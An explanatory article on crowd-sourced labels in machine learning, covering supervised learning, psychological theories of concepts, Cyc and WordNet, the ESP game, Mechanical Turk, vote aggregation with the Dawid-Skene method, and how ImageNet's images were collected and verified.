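# Crowd-sourced human data in machine learning, and how far machines learn human concepts

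## How labels teach a machine, and what human concepts are like

Crowd-sourced human data are the labels, sentences and judgements that large numbers of people supply for training and testing machine-learning systems. Most of these people, usually called crowd workers, work online without special training and receive a small payment per task. Since about 2007 they have named the objects in millions of photographs, written sentences for language software and, more recently, picked the better of two chatbot answers. Much of the progress in image recognition and chatbots depended on this work. Crowd workers did a good deal of it through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks that closed on 30 September 2026.

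A person who calls an animal a cow also knows roughly what cows do, which cows are odd and what else resembles a cow. A machine that outputs "cow" for the same photographs may or may not have anything comparable. Whether it does is a question for psychology as much as engineering, and answering it requires knowing how labels train a machine and what human concepts are like.

### Learning from labelled examples

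The basic method is supervised learning, which starts from a set of examples and the label, or answer, that somebody attached to each. For a photograph of a cat, the example is the grid of numbers that records the picture's colours, and the label is "cat". The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It turns the photograph's numbers into a probability for each label on a fixed list. Training begins with weights that produce more or less random answers and changes them little by little so that the probabilities fit the labels better, without anyone writing down what a cat looks like.

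The loss measures how well a model predicts the labels, and lower is better. For a single example the usual loss is −log p(label), where p(label) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.11 when it is 0.9, and 4.61 when it is 0.01, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a hesitant one.

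Suppose the label is "cat" and the model gives 0.6 to cat, 0.3 to dog and 0.1 to fox. The loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. The model computes a raw score z for each label and converts the scores into probabilities by the rule pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The slope of the loss with respect to each score is p − 1 for the correct label and p for every other label, which here gives −0.4 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox. Training moves against the slope, so the cat score goes up and the other two go down. If the scores moved by exactly those amounts, the probability of cat would rise from 0.6 to 0.74 and the loss would fall to 0.30. In practice, each step changes the weights that produce the scores, usually by a much smaller amount, and averages over a batch of photographs. The model uses the same weights for every picture, so a change that raises the cat score here also shifts its answers for photographs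 it has not yet processed, which is how it comes to give sensible answers about new pictures.

The arithmetic is the same whether or not the label is right. If a worker had mistakenly typed "dog" for the same photograph, the same procedure would have raised the model's score for "dog". Researchers call the answers treated as correct in a dataset its ground truth, wherever they came from.

A model with enough weights can fit its examples by memorising them, which would not help it label new ones. Researchers therefore adjust the weights using one set of labelled examples, the training set, and check the model on a separate set, the test set. Accuracy is the share of test examples for which the model's most probable label matches the ground truth, so 940 matches in 1,000 is an accuracy of 94%. The two sets usually come from a random split of one collection, so they share its peculiarities.

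The model turns a photograph into final scores through a series of intermediate calculations. At each stage, it computes a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, which is its representation of the input. The remaining calculations treat two photographs with nearly the same list as alike. Researchers can therefore compare the model's similarities with those people perceive, separately from the names the model finally produces.

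### What psychologists found about concepts

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the word "concept" has a narrow and a wide use. In the narrow use, a concept is a mental symbol that stands for something, such as birds. In the wide use, it is the body of information a person uses to recognise birds and draw inferences about them. Comparisons with machines mostly concern this body of information. A category is the set of things to which a concept applies.

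On the oldest account, that information is a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out this classical theory, in which a concept consists of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. For example, someone is a bachelor if and only if he is an unmarried man. The theory is attractive because a single list of conditions explains how people learn the concept, how they sort things by it and what it refers to. If human concepts worked like this, one could teach a machine by writing the lists down. But hardly anyone has produced a list that survives scrutiny. Philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief until Edmund Gettier challenged the definition in 1963, and after dozens of papers they still haven't agreed on a replacement.

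Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that all the things a concept covers must share a common feature. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he considers the things we call games. Many have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis take different sorts of skill, and ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but takes little of either. Features shared by one group of games are missing from another. He compares these overlapping similarities to those within a family, whose members may share build, gait or eye colour without any one trait being common to them all. He also compares them to a thread, whose strength comes from overlapping fibres, none of which has to run its whole length.

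*Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) added measurements to that observation about language. The study used six everyday categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and twenty members of each, from the obvious to the far-fetched. Earlier participants had rated on a seven-point scale how well each item fitted their idea of the category, a quality that psychologists call typicality. Among the vehicles, car ranked first and elevator last. Then 400 psychology students each listed the attributes of six items, one from each category, with 90 seconds per item. Each item was described by twenty students. Two judges removed attributes that were plainly false and added attributes that were plainly true of an item but that students had listed only for other members of its category. Each attribute then scored one point for every item in the category that had it,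 from 1 to 20. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of the points of all its attributes.

All twenty members shared exactly one attribute in four of the six categories and none in the other two. Even the shared attributes made poor definitions, since "you eat it" is true of all fruit but also of bread. The scores still followed typicality closely, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons (1 would mean identical orderings). Car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train had 36 attributes in common, while horse, blimp, skates, wheelbarrow and elevator had 2. Rosch and Mervis thought this might explain why people insist that all vehicles have much in common even when they cannot say what. On hearing the word, people may think of cars and buses, which do have much in common. The correlation does not show whether overlap produces typicality, so they also invented categories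 of letter strings in which they could control the overlap. There too, strings with more overlap were easier to learn, quicker to identify and rated more typical.

At the low end of the typicality scale, people begin to doubt whether an item belongs to the category at all. In *Natural categories*, thirty Princeton undergraduates judged which items belonged to which categories, in more than one session. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed with one another about items like bookends, and often contradicted their own earlier answers. A dataset with one label per item must still record bookends as either furniture or not.

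Psychologists have explained typicality in two main ways. In prototype theory, a person stores a summary of the properties that a category's members usually have, and accepts a new thing as a member if it has enough of them. A penguin can't fly, but it has enough of the other properties to count as a bird. In exemplar theory, a person remembers particular members, such as a metal spoon and a wooden spoon, and judges a new object by how similar it is to one or more of them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that both theories may well be necessary to explain the experiments. They differ most clearly over unusual members. If someone has seen two hundred songbirds and one ostrich, the ostrich barely affects their summary of birds, but their memory of it would be enough to recognise the next one.

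Neither theory explains well why people sometimes overrule appearances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that if a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most adults and even children say it is still a dog. They seem to assume that something hidden makes an animal what it is and causes its appearance. Many psychologists therefore think that people also hold small causal theories. The field now largely accepts that people use summaries, remembered examples and theories on different occasions, even for the same subject matter. So there is no single structure in the human head that a machine would have to copy to have the concept of a dog.

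Concepts also differ in generality. A song sparrow is also a sparrow, a bird and an animal, but people generally call it a "bird". Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, called this preferred level the basic level. It is the most general level at which members share many attributes, have similar shapes and people use them with similar movements. Students listed the attributes of objects, and judges corrected the lists. The corrected lists contained no attribute common to all furniture, an average of 7 for chairs, tables and lamps, and 7.8 for narrower kinds such as kitchen chairs. Calling an object a chair therefore gives much more information than calling it furniture, but specifying the kind of chair adds little.

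Naming followed the same pattern. Students wrote names under pictures of 54 objects, in packs of 9, 27 or all 54, and used the basic-level name 532, 533 and 530 times out of about 540 in the three conditions. Even in the full pack, where "guitar" could mean either the folk guitar or the classical guitar, they overwhelmingly used basic-level names. In a follow-up test, they knew most of the more specific names.

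For the students, the basic names were "bird", "fish" and "tree". The researchers had expected "sparrow", "trout" and "maple", based on anthropologists' work on plant names. They suggested that city dwellers know too little about sparrows and maples to tell the kinds apart by many attributes. Consistent with this, a participant who had been an aircraft mechanic could list far more attributes for aeroplanes than the other students, and he distinguished types of plane that they grouped together. The basic level thus depends partly on who is doing the naming. An untrained crowd asked what is in a photograph will probably answer "bird", so anyone who wants "song sparrow" has to ask the question differently or find a birdwatcher.

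### What a set of labels leaves open

A machine trained on labels receives only the labels, not the knowledge people used to choose them. A finite list of labelled examples usually fits an enormous number of rules. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe every object completely, so that there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible objects. Even if someone labels 1,000 of them as cow or not cow, each of the remaining 24 could be either, so 2²⁴ rules, nearly 17 million, agree with every label. Photographs have vastly more than ten features, which leaves room for many more rules.

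A less abstract case is a collection of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every other animal stands on something else. The labels fit a rule that outputs "cow" when the animal is present, one that outputs "cow" when there is grass, and one that requires both. A model that detects only grass, and gives "cow" a probability of 0.99 whenever it finds some, has a loss of 0.01 on every cow in the training set. It also scores perfectly on the test set, because those cows stand on grass too. Only a picture from outside the collection, such as a cow on a beach or an empty meadow, can reveal the mistake. Collecting more photographs of the same sort does not help, because cows do spend their time on grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the cow example to explain shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the dataset but are not part of the concept,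 and cites evidence that real models do fail on cows on beaches. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a similar example with birds, where land or water in the background can stand in for the kind of bird.

People also learn from finitely many examples, and children do not conclude that "cow" means grass, but children bring existing ways of grouping things to those examples. Rosch and colleagues showed three-year-olds three pictures at a time and asked which two were the same kind of thing. When the pair were both cats, or both cars, the children chose correctly 99% of the time, although the two pictures always differed in colour. They could give the right name for only 65%. These children could group some things they could not name, whereas a model in supervised learning is given the name and has to find a grouping that fits it. Training procedures also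 favour some of the rules that fit the examples over others, but not necessarily the ones a three-year-old would favour.

Part of the gap comes from the people who give the examples. Wittgenstein imagines that someone tells him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. The speaker need not have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order. Labellers often haven't thought about such cases either. Everyone would agree, if asked, that a cow on a beach is a cow, so in that case the labels only leave out something people know, but people may have no settled answer about the bookends.

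A machine could therefore share three things with people, and it could share some without the others. It shares their names if it outputs "cow" for ordinary photographs of cows, which accuracy on a test set measures. It shares their category boundaries if it classifies the beach cow, the plastic cow and the bison as they do. It shares the similarities and inferences behind the category if it treats a cow as more like a goat than like a lawn, one cow as a better example than another, and what is true of one cow's stomach as probably true of the next cow's. People, too, can share some of these without the others. *The Relation of Similarity to Naming* compared speakers of Chinese and English on sixty common containers and found that the two languages divide bottles from jars in different places, while the speakers largely agree on how similar the containers are.

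Supervised learning trains a model directly to give the right names. It teaches the boundaries between categories only where there are examples, and the loss contains no term for similarity. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 to "cow" for an example labelled "cow", its loss is 0.36 whether the remaining 0.3 goes to "goat" or to "lorry". The model may still learn to represent cows as close to goats, because the two animals look alike and it uses the same weights for both, but the labels do not require this.

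## From hand-written knowledge to the paid crowd, 1984 to 2008

### Writing common sense down

If labels leave out most of what people know about cows, one remedy is to write the missing knowledge down. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his colleague Mary Shepherd set out to do that in 1984 with a project called Cyc. Dozens of people typed statements of common sense into a database, in a formal language that let a program draw conclusions from them. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives some examples: people eat only when they are awake, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias leave such things out because readers already know them.

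Lenat had considered machine learning and put it aside. He argued that learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, so somebody has to supply the first stock of knowledge by hand. Anyone who knows the usual sizes of boxes and pens can tell that the pen in "The box is in the pen" is an enclosure and the pen in "The pen is in the box" is a writing tool. Lenat did not believe that statistics about which words occur together could resolve such ambiguities.

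By 1995 the project had taken 100 person-years of work. Its staff had entered about a million statements, built from roughly 100,000 basic concepts. That is about 10,000 statements per person per year, or around forty per working day. A later account on neonvagabond.xyz gives the eventual total as about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or nearly $7 a statement. Those later figures are second-hand and are best treated as orders of magnitude.

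Almost every statement turned out to have exceptions. For example, one can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. This fails during heart surgery, when the heart is visible, and in the dark, when neither is. The team therefore assigned each statement to one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions, such as that the people involved are healthy and the light is good. It soon had hundreds of contexts, including weddings, camping trips and supermarkets. At first the team also gave each statement a number for how certain it was. It dropped the numbers because dozens of people were making them up for hundreds of thousands of rules, and afterwards it only occasionally noted that one statement was less likely than another.

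That was sensible engineering, but it left little room for typicality. Rosch and Mervis could measure how poor an example of a vehicle an elevator is because they asked many people, whereas an expert writing statements can only guess. Cyc's statements also connected words mainly to other words, so the rule about noses doesn't help a program find a nose in a photograph.

WordNet, which the psychologist George Miller began at Princeton in 1985, had a narrower purpose. It is a dictionary database that groups English words into synsets, sets of synonyms that each stand for one meaning. "Car" and "automobile" share a synset, but "car" meaning a railway carriage belongs to a different one. Each synset links to more general and more specific ones. For example, the links from "husky" lead up through working dog, dog, canine and carnivore, and eventually to mammal. An early version held about 95,600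 word forms in some 70,100 synsets.

Miller's team drew on psychological theories of how people store words, but WordNet lacks much of what psychologists had measured in concepts. It links "penguin" and "robin" to "bird" in the same way, without recording which is more typical. It doesn't mark the basic level either, so "bird" is just one step between "song sparrow" and "animal". For years it also didn't separate kinds from individuals. Miller and Hristea, in *WordNet Nouns*, illustrate the difference with "woman", which names a class with many members, and "Rosa Parks", which names one person.

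Readers also had trouble telling WordNet's senses apart. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, examined a project in which college students labelled words with their WordNet senses, in about a thousand sentences per word. One of WordNet's designers had helped to train them. When several students labelled the same sentence, pairs of them agreed 95% of the time for "number", 58% for "help" and only 32% for "family", which has 14 noun senses in WordNet. Students know what "family" means, so the problem was probably WordNet's list of senses. A later edition of WordNet dropped two of the senses of "meet" that the project had used.

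Cyc and WordNet depended on a small number of specialists. Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, let anyone with a web browser contribute. Starting in 2000, untrained volunteers typed in statements, either freely or by completing prepared sentences. By the time the project ended in 2016, about 15,000 people had entered more than a million statements in English, roughly as many as Cyc's staff had written by hand by 1995.

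The project aimed to collect knowledge that people take for granted, which is hard to think of on request. *Volunteers Created the Web* (2005) cites an early evaluation in which judges classed about 47% of the statements as general, such as that birds often make nests out of grass, and another 16% as specific facts, such as that Eritrea is part of Africa. A volunteer in front of an empty box may well think of nests, but is unlikely to think of saying that a bird is smaller than a house. *Volunteers Created the Web* proposed searching the text of the web instead, on the view that everyone who had written a page had contributed common sense without meaning to. Developers of language models later took that idea much further.

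### Labels from a game

Naming a picture is far easier than thinking of a fact about birds that people rarely state. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes the ESP game, which made naming pictures entertaining. A server pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same image. They can't see each other's guesses or send messages. Each types words until both have typed the same one, though not necessarily at the same time, and that word becomes a label for the image. In one example, the first player types "purse", "bag" and "brown", the second types "handbag" and then "purse", and the pair moves on. A game lasts two and a half minutes, with points for every match and a large bonus for fifteen. A pair can skip a hard image if both players press the pass button.

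Players are never told to describe the picture, only to type what their partner is typing. But the image is all they have in common, so the best guess is usually a word for something in it.

Once a pair has matched on a word, that word becomes taboo for the image, and later pairs have to match on something else. Otherwise, pairs would keep agreeing on "man" or "picture". The ban also covers the word's plural and phrases that contain it. The screen shows up to six taboo words. When pairs keep passing on an image, the server retires it for several months. The designers could also require several pairs to match on a word before it counted as a label, but in their trial one pair was enough.

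Players could cheat by agreeing in advance, say on a popular website, to type "a" for every image. Random pairing makes this difficult unless very many people join in, and a sudden drop in the time pairs take to match would reveal the cheating. The server can then replace partners with recordings of games played before the cheating began.

Between 9 August and 10 December 2003, 13,630 people played the game without pay and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images, an average of 4.3 labels per image. More than 80% of them played on more than one day, and 33 people played over a thousand games each. Pairs of players produced an average of 3.89 labels a minute. At that rate, 5,000 people playing around the clock would have needed 31 days to give one label to each of the 425 million images that Google then indexed.

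Von Ahn and Dabbish checked the labels in three ways. They searched for ten randomly chosen labels, including "dog" and "smiling", and every image returned fit the label. They asked fifteen people who had not played the game to type six words for each of twenty images, and the three most common words for each image were always among the game's labels. Another fifteen people assessed the first six labels of each of twenty images. On average, they judged that 5.1 of the six would help describe the image to someone who couldn't see it and that 0.1 had nothing to do with it. The second and third checks used only images with more than five labels, of which there were 1,023 at the time, and these may have been easier to agree about than the rest.

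The labels were accurate but rather general. In *ImageNet*, the paper that introduced the image collection of that name, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) placed the game's labels for mammals in WordNet's hierarchy and found that they clustered at the basic level. They were presenting a rival dataset with many more specific categories, and they attributed the clustering to the game's speed. The scoring probably contributed too. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic note in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that players do best with obvious words, and that a program can often predict those words from the labels an image already has.

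A game that rewards players for matching a stranger will favour widely shared words, whatever the players would say on their own. But the students in Rosch and colleagues' naming study also used basic-level names almost every time, without a partner to match or a time limit, so the clustering looks like a reasonable record of what people ordinarily call things. It was a drawback for anyone who wanted a machine to tell Siamese cats from Burmese cats. Von Ahn and Dabbish had foreseen this and suggested separate rooms for players with special knowledge. Most players shown photographs of a university's professors would type "man" or "woman", while the university's students might type the professors' names.

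The game's labels also did not distinguish between different senses of a word. If two players matched on "bank", the label did not record whether they meant a riverside or a financial institution, which WordNet's synsets keep separate. Deng and colleagues could also find only about 60,000 of the game's images in public. According to EduTech Wiki's *ESP game* (2013), Google licensed the game in 2006 to run its own version, intended to improve its image search, and closed that version in September 2011.

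### Buying answers on Mechanical Turk

Players of the ESP game chose the words, so researchers could not ask them specific questions. Mechanical Turk, which Amazon opened in 2005, let anyone with an account buy answers to their own questions.

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) describes how Amazon Mechanical Turk worked. The buyer, or "requester" in Amazon's terms, prepared a batch of short forms called Human Intelligence Tasks, each with one or more questions. The requester set a price per form and the number of different workers who should fill it in, and could also require qualifications, such as a good score on a short test. Workers chose the tasks they wanted and did as many as they liked. The requester then approved the work or refused to pay for it, and could add a bonus for good work. Amazon handled the money and passed messages between requesters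 and workers.

Approval also built up a worker's record, which later requesters could use as a filter. For their study of word senses, Passonneau and Carpenter admitted only workers who had completed 20,000 tasks and had 98% of their work approved. They compared each worker's answers with the majority's as the work came in, and warned those who did very badly. They blocked five of the 228 workers and later let one back. However, requesters knew workers only by an identification code, so someone with two accounts could break Amazon's rules and answer the same question twice, and the requester would count the answers as two independent opinions.

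Until then, linguists and trained annotators had labelled most of the text used in language research. Snow and colleagues tested whether untrained workers could replace them. They took five tasks that already had reference answers, mostly from experts, and bought ten new answers for each item.

| Task | What each worker did | Result from ten workers | Comparison | Labels and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
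| Emotion | Scored 100 headlines for six emotions and for how positive they were | Average correlation of 0.69 with experts | 0.60 for a single expert | 7,000 for $2.00 |
| Word similarity | Rated 30 pairs, such as "boy" and "lad", from 0 to 10 | Correlation of 0.952 with earlier ratings | 0.958 in an earlier study | 300 for $0.20 |
| Entailment | Judged whether one sentence follows from another, for 800 pairs | 89.7% correct | 91% to 96% agreement among experts | 8,000 for $8.00 |
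| Order of events | Chose which of two events came first, for 462 pairs | 94% correct | No expert figure for this version | 4,620 for $13.86 |
| Word sense | Chose among three senses of "president" in 177 passages | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best program | 1,770 for $1.76 |

The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total, or about a tenth of a cent each. The cost was low because workers were paid so little. One worker earned two cents for all thirty similarity ratings. Ten workers finished that task in under eleven minutes, but the entailment judgements took almost four days.

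Single workers were less reliable than single experts, but the average of several workers was usually as reliable as one expert. For the headlines, Snow and colleagues averaged the scores of every possible group of one to ten workers and compared the results with the experts' scores. It took four workers, on average, to match one expert. Anger, disgust and sadness took only two, surprise took nine, and for fear even ten fell slightly short. In the word-sense task, the workers' majority answer differed from the expert label only once, on a passage about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. The expert label wrongly identified him as the head of a company, while nine of the ten workers chose the correct sense.

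Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program on the headline scores. It gave each word the average score of the training headlines containing it, then scored a new headline by averaging its words' scores. On five of the seven scales, the program did better when trained on one worker's answer per headline than on a single expert's answers. They suggest that one expert's labels all share that expert's biases, while answers from several workers mix different ones. Both versions performed poorly, with average correlations with the remaining experts of about 0.14 when trained on workers' answers and 0.12 when trained on an expert's, so the comparison is better evidence about the labels than about the program.

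The tasks suited untrained people because all of them asked for a number or a choice from a short list. For "order of events", Snow and colleagues kept only pairs that the experts had marked as clearly before or after. The three senses of "president" are easy to tell apart, so the result for that word would not carry over to "family". The word-similarity task is still interesting because a crowd directly supplied the judgements of similarity that ordinary labels leave out. These judgements cost twenty cents and agreed closely with earlier studies.

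### Majority vote

A dataset normally stores one label per item, so somebody has to combine the ten answers into one. This is called aggregation, and the simplest method is to take the answer most people gave.

Suppose each worker answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one worker's error on an item doesn't make the others more likely to get it wrong. The majority of three workers is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of 78.4%. With five workers the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with eleven, 92.2%. But if each worker is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more votes lowers that further.

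These gains depend largely on workers making their mistakes independently. Suppose a fifth of the photographs are misleading, such as cheetahs that most people take for leopards, and each worker gets only 20% of these right but 82.5% of the rest. Every worker is still 70% accurate overall, so a requester who checked them one by one would not notice the problem. But three votes now give 75.6% and five give 77.9%, and adding more cannot raise the accuracy much above 80%, because the majority is wrong about almost every misleading photograph. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a real case from a dataset in which annotators marked the names in a text. The annotators all tended to miss the names that were hard to spot, so they agreed with one another in error.

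For the same reason, agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy. Two people who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree every time. Some categories also need more votes than others. ImageNet's builders later asked for more votes on whether an image showed a Burmese cat than on whether it showed a cat.

### Estimating each worker's errors

Majority vote also treats all workers as equally reliable, which they aren't. On Mechanical Turk, a few workers often did much of the work on a task, so one careless person could affect a large share of the labels.

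Suppose worker A is right 90% of the time, and workers B and C are each right 60% of the time. They are asked whether a photograph shows a cat. A says yes and B and C say no, so the majority answer is no. If there is a cat, the probability of getting these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If there is no cat, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If photographs with and without cats are equally common, the probability that this one shows a cat is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, so the best answer is yes.

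A's yes multiplies the odds of a cat by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each no from B or C divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so it would take six workers like B to outweigh A. The starting odds also matter. If only one photograph in ten shows a cat, the same three answers leave the probability of a cat at 0.31.

This calculation requires the workers' accuracies. Snow and colleagues estimated them from items with expert answers, then weighted each worker's vote by the estimate. Weighting raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on entailment and 3.4 on the order of events, across groups of two to ten workers. The method depends on having some expert answers, but requesters usually buy labels because nobody has the answers yet.

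Medicine had faced the same problem much earlier. Doctors who take the same patient's history may record different answers, and the true answers are often unavailable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the true answers. Their method gives each worker an error table instead of a single accuracy. The rows are the possible true answers, the columns are the answers the worker might give, and each entry is the probability that the worker gives the column's answer when the row's answer is true.

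A table holds more information than a single accuracy figure because people make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a worker says yes to 95% of cats but also to 40% of other things. A yes from this worker multiplies the odds of a cat by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, while a no divides them by 0.60/0.05 = 12. If a worker says yes to 90% of cats and 90% of other things, a yes multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1, and a no doesn't change them either. Passonneau and Carpenter found that when one of their workers chose the first sense of the verb "help", the true sense was often the sixth, so even this worker's wrong answers helped to identify the right one.

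Given either the tables or the true answers, one could work out the other. Dawid and Skene start with a rough guess at one and improve each in turn, using a general procedure called expectation-maximisation, or EM. A natural first guess for the probability of each answer is its share of the votes.

The E-step assumes the tables are correct and computes the probability of each possible true answer for every item, as in the example with A, B and C. The probability that item i has true answer k is proportional to πₖ × ∏ e_w(k, y_iw). Here πₖ is the share of items whose true answer is k, e_w(k, l) is the probability that worker w answers l when the truth is k, and y_iw is the answer worker w gave for item i. The product runs over everyone who labelled the item.

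The M-step treats those probabilities as correct and recalculates the tables. An item with a probability of 0.8 of being a cat counts as 0.8 of a cat and 0.2 of something else. Suppose four photographs have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 of being cats, and B answered no, yes, yes and no. The photographs count as 2.1 cats in total, and B said yes to 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 of them, so B's estimated rate of saying yes to a cat is 1.2/2.1, or 57%. They also count as 1.9 non-cats, and B said yes to 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 of those, so B's estimated rate of saying yes to a non-cat is 0.8/1.9, or 42%. The new πₖ is the average probability of k over all the items. The two steps then alternate until the estimates stop changing, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure".

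The model can find the reliable worker without any known answers by using how often the workers agree. If A is right on 90% of items and B and C on 60% each, A and B give the same answer on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of items. So do A and C, but B and C agree on only 52%. If each worker is equally accurate on cats and on other things, only two sets of accuracies fit those three percentages: 90%, 60% and 60%, or 10%, 40% and 40%. Choosing the first set requires assuming that workers are right more often than wrong. As Passonneau and Carpenter observe, the model can't separate truth from lies if too many workers lie. It also needs a lot of data, because with a hundred photographs, chance typically moves an agreement rate by about five percentage points, far more than the gap between 52% and the 50% expected from random guessing.

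Passonneau and Carpenter tried the method on 45 of the words that the college students had labelled, with up to 25 workers per sentence. For 42 of the words, including many on which the students had often disagreed, at least 80% of the sentences got a label with an estimated probability above 0.99. Each final label cost about 33 cents, compared with 70 cents for the students' labels.

Those probabilities are reliable only if the model's assumptions hold. The model treats workers' errors as independent given the true answer, so on the misleading cheetahs, more votes would raise the probability of the wrong label, much as they make a wrong majority look more certain. Passonneau and Carpenter chose not to model the difficulty of individual items, although they thought doing so would be more realistic. The model also assumes that every item has exactly one true answer and counts all disagreement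 as error. Suppose twenty workers, each right 90% of the time on other items, are asked whether bookends are furniture, and twelve say yes while eight say no. With even starting odds, the four extra votes multiply the odds of yes by 9⁴ = 6,561, so the dataset records bookends as furniture with a probability above 99.9%.

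## ImageNet and the turn to large labelled datasets, 2007 to 2021

### A bet on data

In 2007, most researchers in computer vision expected progress to come from better algorithms. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, recall that most of their colleagues thought a vision system had to be carefully designed by hand. Programmers wrote rules that summarised each small patch of a photograph, for instance by the directions of the edges in it. Only the last step, which turned these summaries into a label, learned from examples, and it needed few of them. Caltech-101, one of the standard collections, had about 9,000 images in 101 categories, which a few people in a laboratory could label. Researchers commonly trained on 15 to 30 images per category.

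Fei-Fei Li had helped to make Caltech-101 and had studied how a program might learn a category from a single example. At Princeton in 2007, she began to take the opposite approach, collecting more photographs rather than simplifying the model to stop it from memorising its examples. In *Where have we been?*, a talk on ImageNet's history, Li and Jia Deng describe the aim as moving the field's attention from models to data.

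Her group planned to illustrate the nouns of WordNet, the dictionary database, with hundreds of photographs for each synset. They first considered hiring undergraduates, and estimated how long the work would take. They assumed 40,000 synsets, 10,000 candidate images for each, three people checking every image, and a speed of two images a second. That makes 40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds, or about 19 years for one person working nonstop. This is more than 80 years of full-time work, and at $10 an hour the wages would have come to about $1.7 million.

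The group next considered having a program do part of the labelling. They rejected the idea because a dataset made by a program can only be as good as the best programs of its time, and they wanted a dataset that would help improve those programs. Then they found Mechanical Turk. Between 2007 and 2010, about 49,000 workers from 167 countries worked on the collection, which the group called ImageNet. Divided equally, the estimated 600 million seconds of work would come to less than three and a half hours per worker.

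### Collecting and checking the images

Deng and colleagues collected candidate images for each category by entering the synset's synonyms into several image search engines. The engines returned only a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the group varied the queries. For example, WordNet defines a whippet as a small slender dog of greyhound type, so they searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using the versions of WordNet in those languages. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidates per synset on average. Only about one search result in ten was accurate.

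Each Mechanical Turk worker saw a set of candidate images with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. In the instructions, the group encouraged workers to select images even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered, because it wanted varied pictures.

This yes-or-no question got around the ESP game's bias towards general words. People given a description of a Burmese cat can at least try to say whether a picture shows one. Checking one proposed name also takes less work than finding the right one among thousands. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) reports that most large image-classification datasets came to use the same two steps, with a search engine proposing images and workers verifying them.

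Workers often disagreed about the narrower categories. In an example from Deng and colleagues, six workers judged whether each of three photographs showed a Burmese cat. All six said yes to one, but they split four to two on another and three to three on the last. Asking for the same number of votes for every category would have wasted money on easy categories or left errors in hard ones.

The group therefore let the number of votes vary. For each synset, they first had at least ten workers vote on each image in a random sample of the candidates. They used those votes to calculate how likely an image was to be good, given any smaller number of yes and no votes. For the remaining images, they collected votes until this probability reached a threshold. Their table for two categories follows.

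| Votes so far | Probability that the image shows a cat | Probability that it shows a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1 no | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Suppose the threshold is 0.95. An image for "cat" passes after two yes votes, with a probability of 0.97, and the group can stop paying for votes on it. An image for "Burmese cat" reaches only 0.83 after two yes votes and 0.90 after three, so it needs more. The second yes multiplies the odds of a cat by nearly six, from 5.7 (0.85/0.15) to 32 (0.97/0.03). For a Burmese cat, the second yes only about doubles the odds, from 2.2 to 4.9, and the third raises them to 9. If each later yes multiplied the odds by as much as the third, the image would pass on the fifth vote. Deng and colleagues mention five workers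 as a number that "Burmese cat" might need.

The method adjusts for how hard a category is without expert answers or estimates of each worker's reliability. But if the first ten workers mostly mistake another brown cat for a Burmese, their shared mistake counts as evidence in the table that the image is good, as it would in a majority vote.

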